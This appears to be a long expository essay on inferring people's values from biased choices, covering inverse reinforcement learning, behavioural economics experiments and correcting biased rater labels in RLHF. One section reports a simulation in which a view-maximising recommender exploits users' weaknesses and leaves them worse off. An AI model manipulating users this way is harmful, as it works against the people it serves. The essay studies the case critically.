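Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether improving a model of human behaviour reliably improves the inferred reward function. They first proved that it need not. When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be as close as we like to her true behaviour and still lead to an error more than half as large as the largest possible one. (They measure the error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.)

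Their example is a choice of any number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means the person wants a low number, and θ near 1 means she wants a high one. She is an ordinary noisy chooser, except that if θ is below 0.001 she becomes a billion times more likely to choose a number in one tiny interval, say around 0.9. The learner's model of her omits this quirk, so when she chooses 0.9, the learner infers that she wants high numbers, although the choice is strong evidence that she wants very low ones. The interval can be so narrow that the quirk hardly changes her overall behaviour.

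A bias that strikes at exactly the actions in the learner's data is unlikely, and Hong and colleagues rule it out with an assumption about smoothness. Roughly, as an option becomes more rewarding, a person who already prefers it never switches away from it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make her choose vanilla. With this assumption, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

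The model's error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and the person's behaviour, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c measures how sharply her behaviour changes with her reward function. If c is 1 and the model's error is 0.02, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving that limit would require cutting the model's error to a quarter. The employee who always keeps the default behaves the same way whatever the reward function, so no positive c exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

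Hong and colleagues checked the result with several simulated biases, and then with ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was. As the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they actually played, its estimate of the location steadily improved.

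This is one of the few tests to use real human behaviour, and it worked because the experimenters had assigned the goal. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true reward function is identifiable, and they treat identifiability as a separate issue. For loss aversion it is the main issue, because their measure of a model's error compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts from her true reward function, so nobody can calculate the error without knowing that function.

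Suppose the woman really does mind losses 2.25 times as much as gains, but a learner wrongly assumes that this weight is a bias in her planner. Given her true reward function, the learner's model of her planner would apply the weight a second time and predict that she acts as though losses count about five times as much as gains. It would predict that she refuses an even chance of winning $300 or losing $100, which she would in fact accept. This large error doesn't show up in the learner's predictions, because the learner fits a wrong reward function that counts all dollars equally, and with that function the model predicts every choice correctly.

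### People who are still learning, and people of unequal skill

The methods described so far assume that a person's planner stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

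What the observer can learn depends on how she improves. Suppose we know only that her average loss from choosing the wrong film shrinks towards zero. Then, by assuming that whatever she chose last is best, he can choose for her nearly as well as she chooses for herself. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes each genre. Once she watches only thrillers, he can't tell from her choices whether she mildly dislikes comedies or can't stand them.

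If she instead becomes a Boltzmann chooser with a known β, the observer can also recover how much more she values one genre than another by counting how often she picks each. With β = 1 and long-run shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the first genre is worth ln(60/30), or about 0.7, more to her than the second, and the second is worth about 1.1 more than the third. Her early experiments matter less as the record grows. As in Chan and colleagues' theorem, her continuing mistakes make the measurement possible.

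The model is close to Plott's view that people have stable preferences and need practice to discover them. It assumes that she has a true reward function and gets closer to discovering it. If her early choices helped create her taste for thrillers, the observer would be recovering a reward function that didn't exist when he started watching.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no model of the planner. Its learner observes several people and assumes only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. It discards every reward function on which any of them would have done worse than her limit allows, and keeps the rest. Adding people can only shrink the remaining set, and if their behaviour is varied enough, the set can shrink to the right answer even if none of them is close to optimal.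 Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods, which look for the single most likely reward function, remain badly wrong.

The conclusions depend heavily on the limits. Suppose an adviser assumes that refusing the $200/$100 toss costs the woman at most $20. If she values every dollar equally, refusing costs her $50, so he must reject that account of her values. If he sets the limit at $60, he can keep that account. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and the limit is a normative assumption stated as a number. Because the limit is explicit, the adviser can vary it and see how his conclusions change.

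Another limitation of the method is that, as in Amin and Singh's experiments, no behaviour can rule out a reward function that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need further rules for choosing among the reward functions that remain. They also assume that everyone they observe shares the same true reward function. This is plausible for people doing an assigned job with varying skill, but if people were choosing their own pensions, differences in their values would look like mistakes.

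### Knowing the bias before the values

All of these methods require a system to learn how people go wrong, and Gorman and Armstrong warn that this knowledge is dangerous in itself. A system that has learned only a person's weaknesses can achieve its goals without giving her anything, whereas one that has learned only her values has to offer her something she wants in order to influence her.

They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to her preferences, and five to tricks that exploit her irrationality, such as cliffhangers. If D is the squared distance between the video and her preferences, and T is the squared distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her, the chance that she watches the whole video is e^(−D − T). Her benefit from watching is 10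 − 100D, where 0 is what she would get from doing something else, so it depends only on how well the video matches her preferences.

Suppose one video suits her tastes well but has the wrong tricks (D = 0.02, T = 0.6). She would gain 8 points from it and has a 54 per cent chance of finishing it. Another video suits her badly but has exactly the right tricks (D = 0.2, T = 0). She would lose 10 points from it and has an 82 per cent chance of finishing it. A recommender that maximizes completed views will choose the second video.

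Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. When a recommender was given both the users' preferences and their weaknesses, users watched its videos about 77 per cent of the time and ended up about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. When a recommender always chose the video the user would like best, users watched only 46 per cent of the time but ended up about 3 points better off. A recommender given only the weaknesses at the start did the most harm early on, but became less harmful as it learned the preferences. One given only the preferences did the least harm of the recommenders that optimised for views, but became more harmful as it learned which tricks worked.

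They conclude that a system should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. This advice is hard to follow because Armstrong himself proved with Mindermann that no system can infer values from behaviour without assuming something about biases. The simulation also supports giving a system the goal of satisfying users' preferences more than it supports learning values first. Over time, every recommender that pursued views approached the same loss of 2.4 points, whatever it knew at the start. The one that benefited users knew their preferences and tried to satisfy them.

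## Evidence that an effect is a mistake

An experimenter who tells a learner that the woman's only goal is to win money has already decided that her loss aversion is a mistake. Her ordinary choices can't show whether he is right, but other evidence might. Researchers have studied what people choose when they are better informed, whether they revise choices that conflict, how they feel about the results, and how they reach a decision. Each of these counts as evidence of a mistake only once we adopt a criterion of error, and each relies on a different criterion.

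### Better-informed choices

Most American shops display prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. A shopper who forgets the tax may buy things she would not have bought at the full price. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested this in a supermarket in northern California, where the tax was 7.375 per cent. For three weeks they added a second tag showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories. Sales of these products fell by 7.6 per cent relative to untagged products and to two other stores.

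A 1 per cent price increase reduced sales of such products by about 1.59 per cent. If shoppers had been ignoring the 7.375 per cent tax, tags that included it should have reduced sales by about 11.7 per cent (1.59 × 7.375). The actual fall was about 65 per cent of that, so shoppers normally respond to the tax only 35 per cent as strongly as to the price.

This happened because customers didn't think about the tax while shopping, not because they didn't know about it. When the researchers surveyed 91 customers, three-quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer knew whether seven out of eight products were taxable.

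This test for error assumes that people choose correctly when they can see the full price. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if people are also biased in how they respond to prices, as someone influenced by an anchor would be. They also assume that the tax affects shoppers only through what they buy, which leaves out the effort of remembering it. By their calculation, someone who spends $1,000 on a product might lose only $5 by ignoring a 10 per cent tax. She is right to ignore it if remembering it all year is more than $5 worth of trouble.

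A sceptic could also say that the 750 tags put shoppers off because they were unfamiliar. The experiment can't exclude this, so Chetty and colleagues turned to beer, which American states tax twice. The excise tax is included in the displayed price, while the sales tax is added at the till. Using records from 1970 to 2003, they estimated that a 1 per cent increase in the price through excise tax reduced beer consumption by 0.87 per cent, while the same increase through sales tax reduced it by 0.20 per cent. Sales tax also raises the price of some other goods, which makes switching away from beer less attractive, but correcting for this raises the sales tax figure only to 0.33 per cent. The gap remained when they measured changes over three years. There were no added tags in this study, so it answers the objection fairly well.

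Running costs are even easier to overlook, because the bill arrives months later. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, gave 1,533 people across the United States $10 each to spend on either one compact fluorescent light bulb or four incandescent ones. Each person made 15 choices at different prices, read some information, and then made 15 more. One of the 30 choices was carried out. Some people read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, and had to type in the difference. This information raised the fluorescent bulb's market share by about 12 percentage points and the average amount people would pay for it by $2.30.

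To treat the $2.30 as a measure of error, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information is a "pure nudge", which corrects ignorance and inattention and does nothing else. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. People might, for example, have bought the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. To make it harder to guess what the researchers wanted, one version of the information also mentioned that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and are slow to warm up. It had about the same effect as the version that didn't mention these drawbacks.

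Their second experiment is harder to reconcile with the assumption. They gave shoppers in a home improvement store information about energy costs. The information had no statistically significant effect, and they could rule out an increase in market share of much more than 5 percentage points. Perhaps these shoppers already knew about the savings, or the store distracted them. If they were distracted, giving people information isn't enough to produce an informed choice.

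The online experiment also shows why a learner should observe the same person before and after they read the information. Suppose one shopper would pay $3 extra for the fluorescent bulb before reading it and $1 extra afterwards, while another would go from $1 to $3. At any price, the same number of them would buy the bulb before and after. A learner who saw only sales figures would therefore think the information made no difference, although both shoppers had been wrong by $2. In Allcott and Taubinsky's data, an estimate based on market shares was about half the average error they measured among shoppers close to switching.

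Taxes and electricity bills suit this method because we can say what the shopper overlooked. Goldin and Reck point out that the method requires a situation in which everyone chooses what they most prefer, and that with defaults there is often no reason to think we have observed one. Whether a firm enrolls an employee by default, for example, doesn't affect how wisely she chooses.

The woman's coin toss poses the same problem. She already knows that she has an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If her adviser told her that 100 such tosses would earn her $5,000 on average, she might accept one. Her acceptance wouldn't show whether he had corrected an error or persuaded her to think about 99 bets that nobody has offered her.

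### Choices that people revise

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, found that his own choices between gambles violated his axioms. He changed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) turned this into a criterion under which breaking an axiom is a mistake if the person would stop once she understood both the axiom and her choices.

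One of the six axioms they studied is *independence*. Suppose someone prefers $20 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $30. Now suppose a preliminary draw leaves her with nothing 75 per cent of the time and otherwise gives her the option she picked. Independence requires her to still pick the $20, because the draw affects both options equally. But when people see only the overall odds, a 25 per cent chance of $20 or a 20 per cent chance of $30, many switch to the $30. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts this switch.

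Nielsen and Rehbeck first explained each axiom with coloured circles and asked people whether they wanted it to make some of their choices for them, with real money at stake. People said yes about 85 per cent of the time. They then chose between gambles designed to tempt them into violating the axioms, and those who had adopted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed people where their choices conflicted with an axiom they had adopted. People could change their choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave the conflict alone.

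People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of these conflicts, gave up the axiom in 13 per cent, and left more than a third unresolved.

People might agree to whatever rule an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. Participants adopted these opposite rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't accepting every rule they saw. They could also give up an axiom or change nothing.

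However, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and compared how often people revised their choices to fit each axiom with how often they did so to fit its opposite. They found a convincing difference for only two of the six axioms. One was transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose A over C. The other requires that removing a rejected option from a set of three doesn't change a person's choice. Their own experiment, with 451 people, confirmed the result for this second axiom, though the effects were smaller.

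Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence about independence, the axiom that prospect theory violates in the example with the $20 and the $30. Other researchers have also found that people keep violating it after hearing the arguments for it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47 per cent is therefore far from enough evidence for a learner to treat every prospect-theory effect as a mistake.

People may also leave a choice unrevised without standing by it. Dominance was another axiom without a convincing difference. It requires people to take a gamble that gives them a better chance of beating any given amount, and hardly anyone would deliberately choose worse odds of the same prizes. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when somebody points them out. If so, people may leave choices unrevised more often because they are confused than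 because they stand by them.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, developed a procedure that deals with this problem. After collecting people's first answers, which they call "untutored", they break each conflict between a person's choices into steps small enough to be self-evident, show her the conflict, and let her reconsider. In the example above, they might ask her at one step whether she would want to change her mind if the preliminary draw went her way. Such steps make her more likely to understand the conflict, but they also give the researchers more opportunity to lead her towards the answer they favour.

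*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes studies of this kind as involving either "education" or "preaching", and raises the possibility that people break the axioms on purpose because they think doing so is rational. Someone might take a certain $20 because she would deeply regret gambling it away. If she has a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing whichever option she picks, she has less reason to blame herself for losing, so she takes the longer odds. If that regret matters to her, the two choices only appear to conflict.

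It is unclear whether reflection reveals people's values or changes them. Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical about relying on people's judgements of their own rationality, because these can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions and because people are partly blind to their own biases. A person's considered view may therefore depend partly on what she heard last.

To help separate the two, researchers could give half of the participants the best argument for independence and the other half the best argument against it. If both groups ended up making the same choices, reflection would probably have uncovered something they already cared about. If each group followed the argument it had heard, the experiment would mainly have measured persuasion. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite axioms partly test this, but they are deliberately unappealing, and rejecting a silly rule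 is easier than resisting a good argument. Their follow-up experiment on independence doesn't settle the question either. People who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning were *more* likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom, perhaps because they had more real mistakes to correct or because they were more willing to defer.

The woman's refusal of the toss violates none of the six axioms, because loss aversion from a fixed reference point is compatible with all of them. The gambles in the experiment also had no losses. But if she refuses the toss and then accepts it after paying the $100 deposit, her adviser can show her that the final amounts are identical in the two decisions. If she says that she should have accepted both times, the criterion supports account A, on which her loss aversion distorts her choices. If she says that losing money she already has feels different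 from failing to win it, she is describing account C, on which loss aversion is part of what she cares about.

### Feelings after the outcome

That answer includes a prediction about her feelings, which could be wrong. Suppose losing $100 turns out to feel only 1.2 times as bad as winning $100 feels good. If we score the toss by those feelings instead of by the 2.25 in her choices, we get

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 1.2 × 100 = +40

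She refused it to avoid a loss that would have hurt much less than she expected. If feelings are what she cares about, refusing was a mistake, as it would be for any ratio below 2. So her loss aversion could be partly a value and partly an error, even on account C.

Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert looked for such an error in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006). In two studies, they compared how people predicted they would feel about winning or losing in a gambling task with how they felt when they gambled. People expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but when they lost, it affected them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain the loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. Kermer and colleagues concluded that the difference between the effects of losses and gains was greater in people's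 forecasts than in their experience.

McGraw, Larsen, Kahneman and Schkade challenged this sort of comparison in *Comparing Gains and Losses* (2010). People rating their feelings may compare a loss with other losses and a gain with other gains, so "moderately bad" and "moderately good" needn't describe feelings of equal strength. In their experiments, losses had more impact than gains when the task encouraged people to compare the two directly, but not when it discouraged this.

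The criticism weakens Kermer and colleagues' other finding less. If someone predicts that a loss will feel very bad and later rates it as only slightly bad, both ratings concern a loss, so comparing them doesn't require a common unit for gains and losses. So there is reasonable evidence that people overestimate how much small losses will hurt. But to advise the woman we need the ratio between her losses and her gains, which the ratings measure badly. How people feel after losing a small stake in a laboratory may also be a poor guide to how they would feel after losing the rent.

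Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proposed a more general criterion in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They distinguish *decision utility*, the weight that an outcome has in someone's choices, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels. The experienced utility of an episode is the sum of how good or bad it feels at each moment. A choice is a mistake by this standard if another option would have produced a higher total.

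Memory can lead people to make such mistakes. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged the trials largely by how they ended, and the longer one ended less badly.

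It doesn't follow that they chose wrongly. The water was unpleasant for a minute or so, but people may remember it for much longer, and someone might sensibly choose the experience that leaves the better memory. A defender of experienced utility can reply that memories also feel good or bad, so we should add those moments to the total. This is fair if the person choosing cares only about feelings. But people also want things they will never experience, such as their children's happiness after they die. An assistant that maximised the woman's experienced utility might take the toss and then help her forget the result if she lost.

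### How people reach their choices

Another way to look for error is to examine the calculation behind a choice. If someone's method of getting what she wants is faulty, the choices it leads to are mistakes, however she feels about them later. But we usually need to know what she wants before we can call the method faulty.

Ryan Oprea avoided this problem in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). Suppose that 10 out of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. In the ordinary task, a person receives the contents of one box drawn at random, so she has a 10 per cent chance of getting $25. In what Oprea calls the *deterministic mirror*, she receives the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. She has to work through the same numbers in the mirror as in the gamble, but she faces no risk.

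Someone with the 1992 median parameters would value the gamble at about $3.70, which could express a taste for long shots. But if she also values the mirror at $3.70, she is offering $3.70 for a certain $2.50, and no taste for risk can explain that. Almost everyone can accept this criterion of error, because it requires only that a person who wants money should prefer more of it.

Oprea found that people valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles. They behaved as though they were distorting probabilities when there were none, and averse to losses when they couldn't lose anything. People who showed these patterns most strongly with the mirrors also tended to show them most strongly with the gambles. He concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from preferences about risk.

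In a comment published in 2025, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argued that many participants hadn't understood the mirrors. About three-quarters had answered at least one comprehension question wrong. A participant who thought that a mirror was a gamble would value it like one. Banki and colleagues found that the patterns were much weaker for mirrors than for gambles among participants who answered every question correctly, as we would expect if prospect theory is about risk.

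Some of this evidence is compatible with Oprea's interpretation. People who answer every question correctly are probably also better at arithmetic or more careful, so excluding everyone else removes many of the people who find the task difficult. If difficulty causes the errors, they should be rarer among those who remain. But if the remaining participants price mirrors correctly and still treat gambles as prospect theory describes, difficulty in averaging the boxes is a poor explanation of how they value gambles. The experiment provides good evidence that some apparent risk preferences are miscalculations, but it doesn't show how many.

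A learner could use the method on one person. If the woman values mirrors correctly but still turns down the toss, her adviser has less reason to blame her refusal on bad arithmetic. If she misjudges mirrors and the toss in the same way, he has some reason to discount her refusal, though she might be bad at averaging and also hate losing money.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside someone's decision procedure would reveal much more. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet rather than folding. She has a full house of kings and tens, which beats anything he could hold except four tens. That hand is very unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence.

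She may want to win the money and expect to, because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In that case she has taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and calls because she expects to lose. Every outcome of this hand has opposite scores under the two motives, yet both lead her to call.

Suppose we can read the program Alice runs. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50 per cent, so she wants money. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *below* 50 per cent, so she wants Bob to have the money.

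Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we can infer the motive from the program only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number described as "her chance of winning" in the second program is really *Bob's* chance of winning. Alice then calls because she takes his confidence for a bluff, and she wants the money after all. Reinterpreting that one number changes the motive we infer, even though the code is the same. A brain doesn't even have labelled variables, so a researcher would have to work out what its activity represents before reading someone's motives from it.

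They acknowledge that in practice we could learn about a human Alice by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. If she called when she was sure to lose, we would suspect that she wanted him to win. But this assumes that she is competent enough to avoid losing when she wants to win.

### Removing the bias from a measured value

Some researchers make such assumptions and calculate what a person's values would be without the bias. Medicine provides a high-stakes example. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness is indifferent between living with it and having an operation with a 90 per cent chance of restoring full health and a 10 per cent chance of killing her. If full health is worth 1 and death is worth 0, expected utility theory implies that living with the illness is worth 0.90.

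Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker argued in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001) that such answers need correcting. The patient probably takes her present condition as the reference point. A cure is then a gain and death is a loss, and she gives the loss extra weight. If living with the illness is really worth u, the cure would gain her 1 − u and death would cost her u. Her indifference therefore means that

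w⁺(0.9) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(0.1) × u

With the 1992 medians, w⁺(0.9) is about 0.71, w⁻(0.1) is about 0.17 and λ is 2.25, so u is about 0.65. If a surgeon then offers another operation with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of death, a doctor who uses 0.90 for u should advise against it, while one who uses 0.65 should recommend it.

The correction depends on the value of λ, which researchers dispute. If we keep the 1992 weights but use the average λ of 1.31 that Walasek and colleagues found, u is about 0.76. If we use 1.955, from the larger meta-analysis, u is about 0.68. An operation with a 70 per cent chance of success falls between the two, so the doctor's advice would depend on which estimate of λ she used.

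Bleichrodt and colleagues did have evidence for their approach. The two standard methods are to fix the outcomes and ask what probability of success would make the gamble as good as the certain option, as in the example, or to fix the gamble and ask which certain outcome would be equally good. Expected utility theory implies that both methods should yield the same utilities, but in practice they don't. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy. This result is impressive, but while it helps identify the choice model, it doesn't determine the patient's values. A patient who really did dread losing the life she has would give the same answers, and by correcting them the doctor would remove something she cares about.

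In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to the whole approach of subtracting the bias from someone's choices. They argue that anyone who does this is picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's consistent preferences. But psychologists who study how people choose have found no evidence that one mental process works out consistent preferences and others then distort them.

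Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily produce such preferences either. A cafeteria customer might take the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there. Infante and colleagues consider someone like him whose attention, memory and reasoning are unlimited. He might still find whichever food he sees first more appealing. He would know every fact about both foods and make no error in logic, but which one to want doesn't follow from facts and logic.

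Their objection is strongest when people form a value only once they are asked for it, as the woman may have done with the keyboard. Subtracting the anchor's effect from her bid would then give a value she never held.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner agent. A doctor can say that her patient would have chosen differently if she had understood the risks, without supposing that a perfectly rational patient lives inside the real one. This seems right for particular errors. It is less convincing as a defence of the complete correction from 0.90 to 0.65, because there the doctor hasn't identified anything the patient misunderstood and has assumed that anyone who departs from expected utility theory would prefer to follow it.

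Another reply is that someone has to decide. Sugden thinks economists should give people opportunities and leave them to choose, however inconsistent their choices are. This works well in a cafeteria, but it helps less when the patient is unconscious, when a health service has to decide which treatments to pay for, or when someone has asked an assistant to choose for her. Whoever decides will need some figure for how bad the illness is. Using 0.90 also assumes something, that the patient's loss aversion is entirely part of her values.

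The economist Douglas Bernheim offers a narrower test in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). Under this test, a choice counts as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, and would have chosen differently otherwise. The test doesn't require her preferences to be consistent or to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so it doesn't assume an inner rational agent. The shoppers who forgot the sales tax meet the first condition, and Chetty and colleagues' tags provide evidence that they meet the second.

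The test divides up each of the four effects, sometimes in surprising ways:

| Effect | A mistake by this test | Not a mistake by this test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | she refuses the toss because she overestimates how much losing would upset her | she knows the odds and how losing would feel, and still refuses |
| Framing | a reader doesn't realise that if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die | a reader sees both wordings together and still answers them differently |
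| Status quo bias | an employee stays in her pension plan because she thinks a ten-minute form would take all day | she knows how long the form takes and can't face it |
| Anchoring | she takes a random number for a hint about quality | she knows that the number is random and still bids more after a high one |

(The left-hand column assumes that she would have chosen differently if she had known better.)

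The last row is awkward for Bernheim's test, because nearly everyone regards anchoring as a bias whether or not the person understands what is happening. If she understands the keyboard and the terms of the sale both times, the test gives no reason to prefer her bid of $16 to her bid of $56. Infante and colleagues might regard this as the correct result.

The first row depends on what counts as a consequence. If the consequences of the toss are only the amounts of money, the woman understands them perfectly and her refusal isn't a mistake. If they include how she will feel, she may have misunderstood them, and her adviser needs evidence about her feelings. He has to settle what counts as a consequence before he can use Bernheim's test to decide what to do.

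## Biased comparisons in the training of language models

Developers of language models have the adviser's problem on a larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes the Bradley-Terry formula as the backbone of reward modelling. It also warns that preferences depend on framing and change during labelling, and the formula has no term for either.

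### How a shared bias becomes a reward

Suppose a user describes the toss that pays $200 or costs $100, and asks whether to take it. One answer recommends declining and the other recommends accepting. Of 100 raters, 75 prefer the first answer. Suppose also that account A is true of them, so they value every dollar equally and their loss aversion has misled them. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry fit gives

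score(decline) − score(accept) = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Another thousand raters with the same bias would only make the estimate more precise.

The developer might suspect that the raters are unreliable and lower β to 0.5 for every label. Since the labels determine only the product of β and the gap, this would double the fitted gap to 2.20. Raising β to 2 instead would shrink the gap to 0.55, but the same answer stays ahead for any positive β.

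To reverse the order, the developer has to treat some labels differently from others. Let d be the lead of the biased answer, β₁ the value used for labels that favour it, and β₂ the value used for the rest. Three labels in every four favour the biased answer, so the fit looks for the d that minimises

L(d) = −3 ln σ(β₁d) − ln σ(−β₂d)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this curve at d = 0 is (β₂ − 3β₁)/2. The curve has a single lowest point, which lies below zero only if that slope is positive. The unbiased answer therefore comes out ahead only if β₁ is less than a third of β₂.

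| β on labels for the biased answer | β on labels for the other answer | Lead of the biased answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.64 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.90 |

In the last row, the developer has guessed wrong about which labels are biased. The raters' choices are the same in all five rows, so the developer can't tell from them whether the fourth row or the fifth has the right correction without already knowing which labels are biased.

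The next stage of training magnifies any gap in the reward model. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a standard result for the ideal outcome, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of 1.10 and τ = 0.25, the odds grow by a factor of 81. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then recommend "decline" about 99 per cent of the time, although a quarter of the raters disagreed.

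### Setting β label by label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a second language model to decide which labels to distrust. This judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and each label then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a label with D = 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05. The ratio between these is about 20, and a ratio of 3 is enough to overturn a three-to-one majority. If the judge's scores for the two answers lie equally far on either side of 0.40, a difference of only about 0.07 between them gives a ratio of 3.

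The judge has to assess both the question and the answer the rater chose. When Horter and colleagues let β depend on the question alone, the trained model was right 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent with a constant β. This is expected, because lowering β on every label about a question can't change which answer is ahead.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The CogBias dataset supplied about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to two options, one correct or least biased and the other typical of the bias. They simulated the raters by generating three labels favouring the biased option for every label favouring the correct one. They then trained a reward model on the labels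 and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

The table shows how often the trained model chose the correct option on CogBias, including runs with other ratios of biased labels:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Constant β | β set label by label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model was right 42.4 per cent of the time. In the middle row, a quarter of the labels favoured the correct option, but after training with a constant β the model almost never chose it. Constant β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, and neither did values chosen at random.

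On BRU, the method got 49.2 per cent right, compared with about 10 per cent for a constant β. It also beat the original model by 8.3 points, but the test had only 21 questions and that difference wasn't statistically significant. On 100 anchoring questions from CogBias, the model trained on BRU got 44.3 per cent right, compared with 37.7 per cent for the original, so some of what it learned about anchoring carried over to new questions.

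Since three labels in four pointed the wrong way, the information that corrected them must have come from somewhere else. Some of it came from what the judge already knew about biases. The rest came from the answer key. Horter and colleagues describe choosing k and θ by trying many values on a validation set and keeping those that best separated correct preferences from biased ones. (For BRU, the value of θ they list is simply the median of the judge's scores, which needs no key.)

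They also gave the CogBias judge a calibration set of 20 labelled examples per bias. For some biases the judge tended to mark the wrong answer as the biased one, and the examples showed where to reverse its scores. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed decomposition differs from the reasonable one by the same kind of sign change, but here people who knew the right answers could supply the correct sign.

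The method depends on an accurate judge. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, setting β separately for each label improved the trained model's accuracy by over 80 points compared with a constant β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55 per cent accurate, the improvement was at most one point. This is good evidence that a competent judge can prevent mostly wrong labels from ruining a model. But the simulated raters differed only in whether they showed a known bias, whereas real raters also disagree about what makes a good answer.

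### Questions without an answer key

Horter and colleagues open with a puzzle about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is logically impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who understands this has no reason to defend her first answer.

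The question about the coin toss has no such key. If the judge treats loss aversion as a bias, it will give a high D to labels for "decline", and the model will learn to recommend the toss. If it treats loss aversion as a legitimate concern, those labels will keep their weight and the model will learn to recommend declining. Calibrating the judge wouldn't settle which treatment is right, because someone would first have to decide which answer to mark as biased in the 20 examples. That decision is the normative assumption that separates account A from account C.

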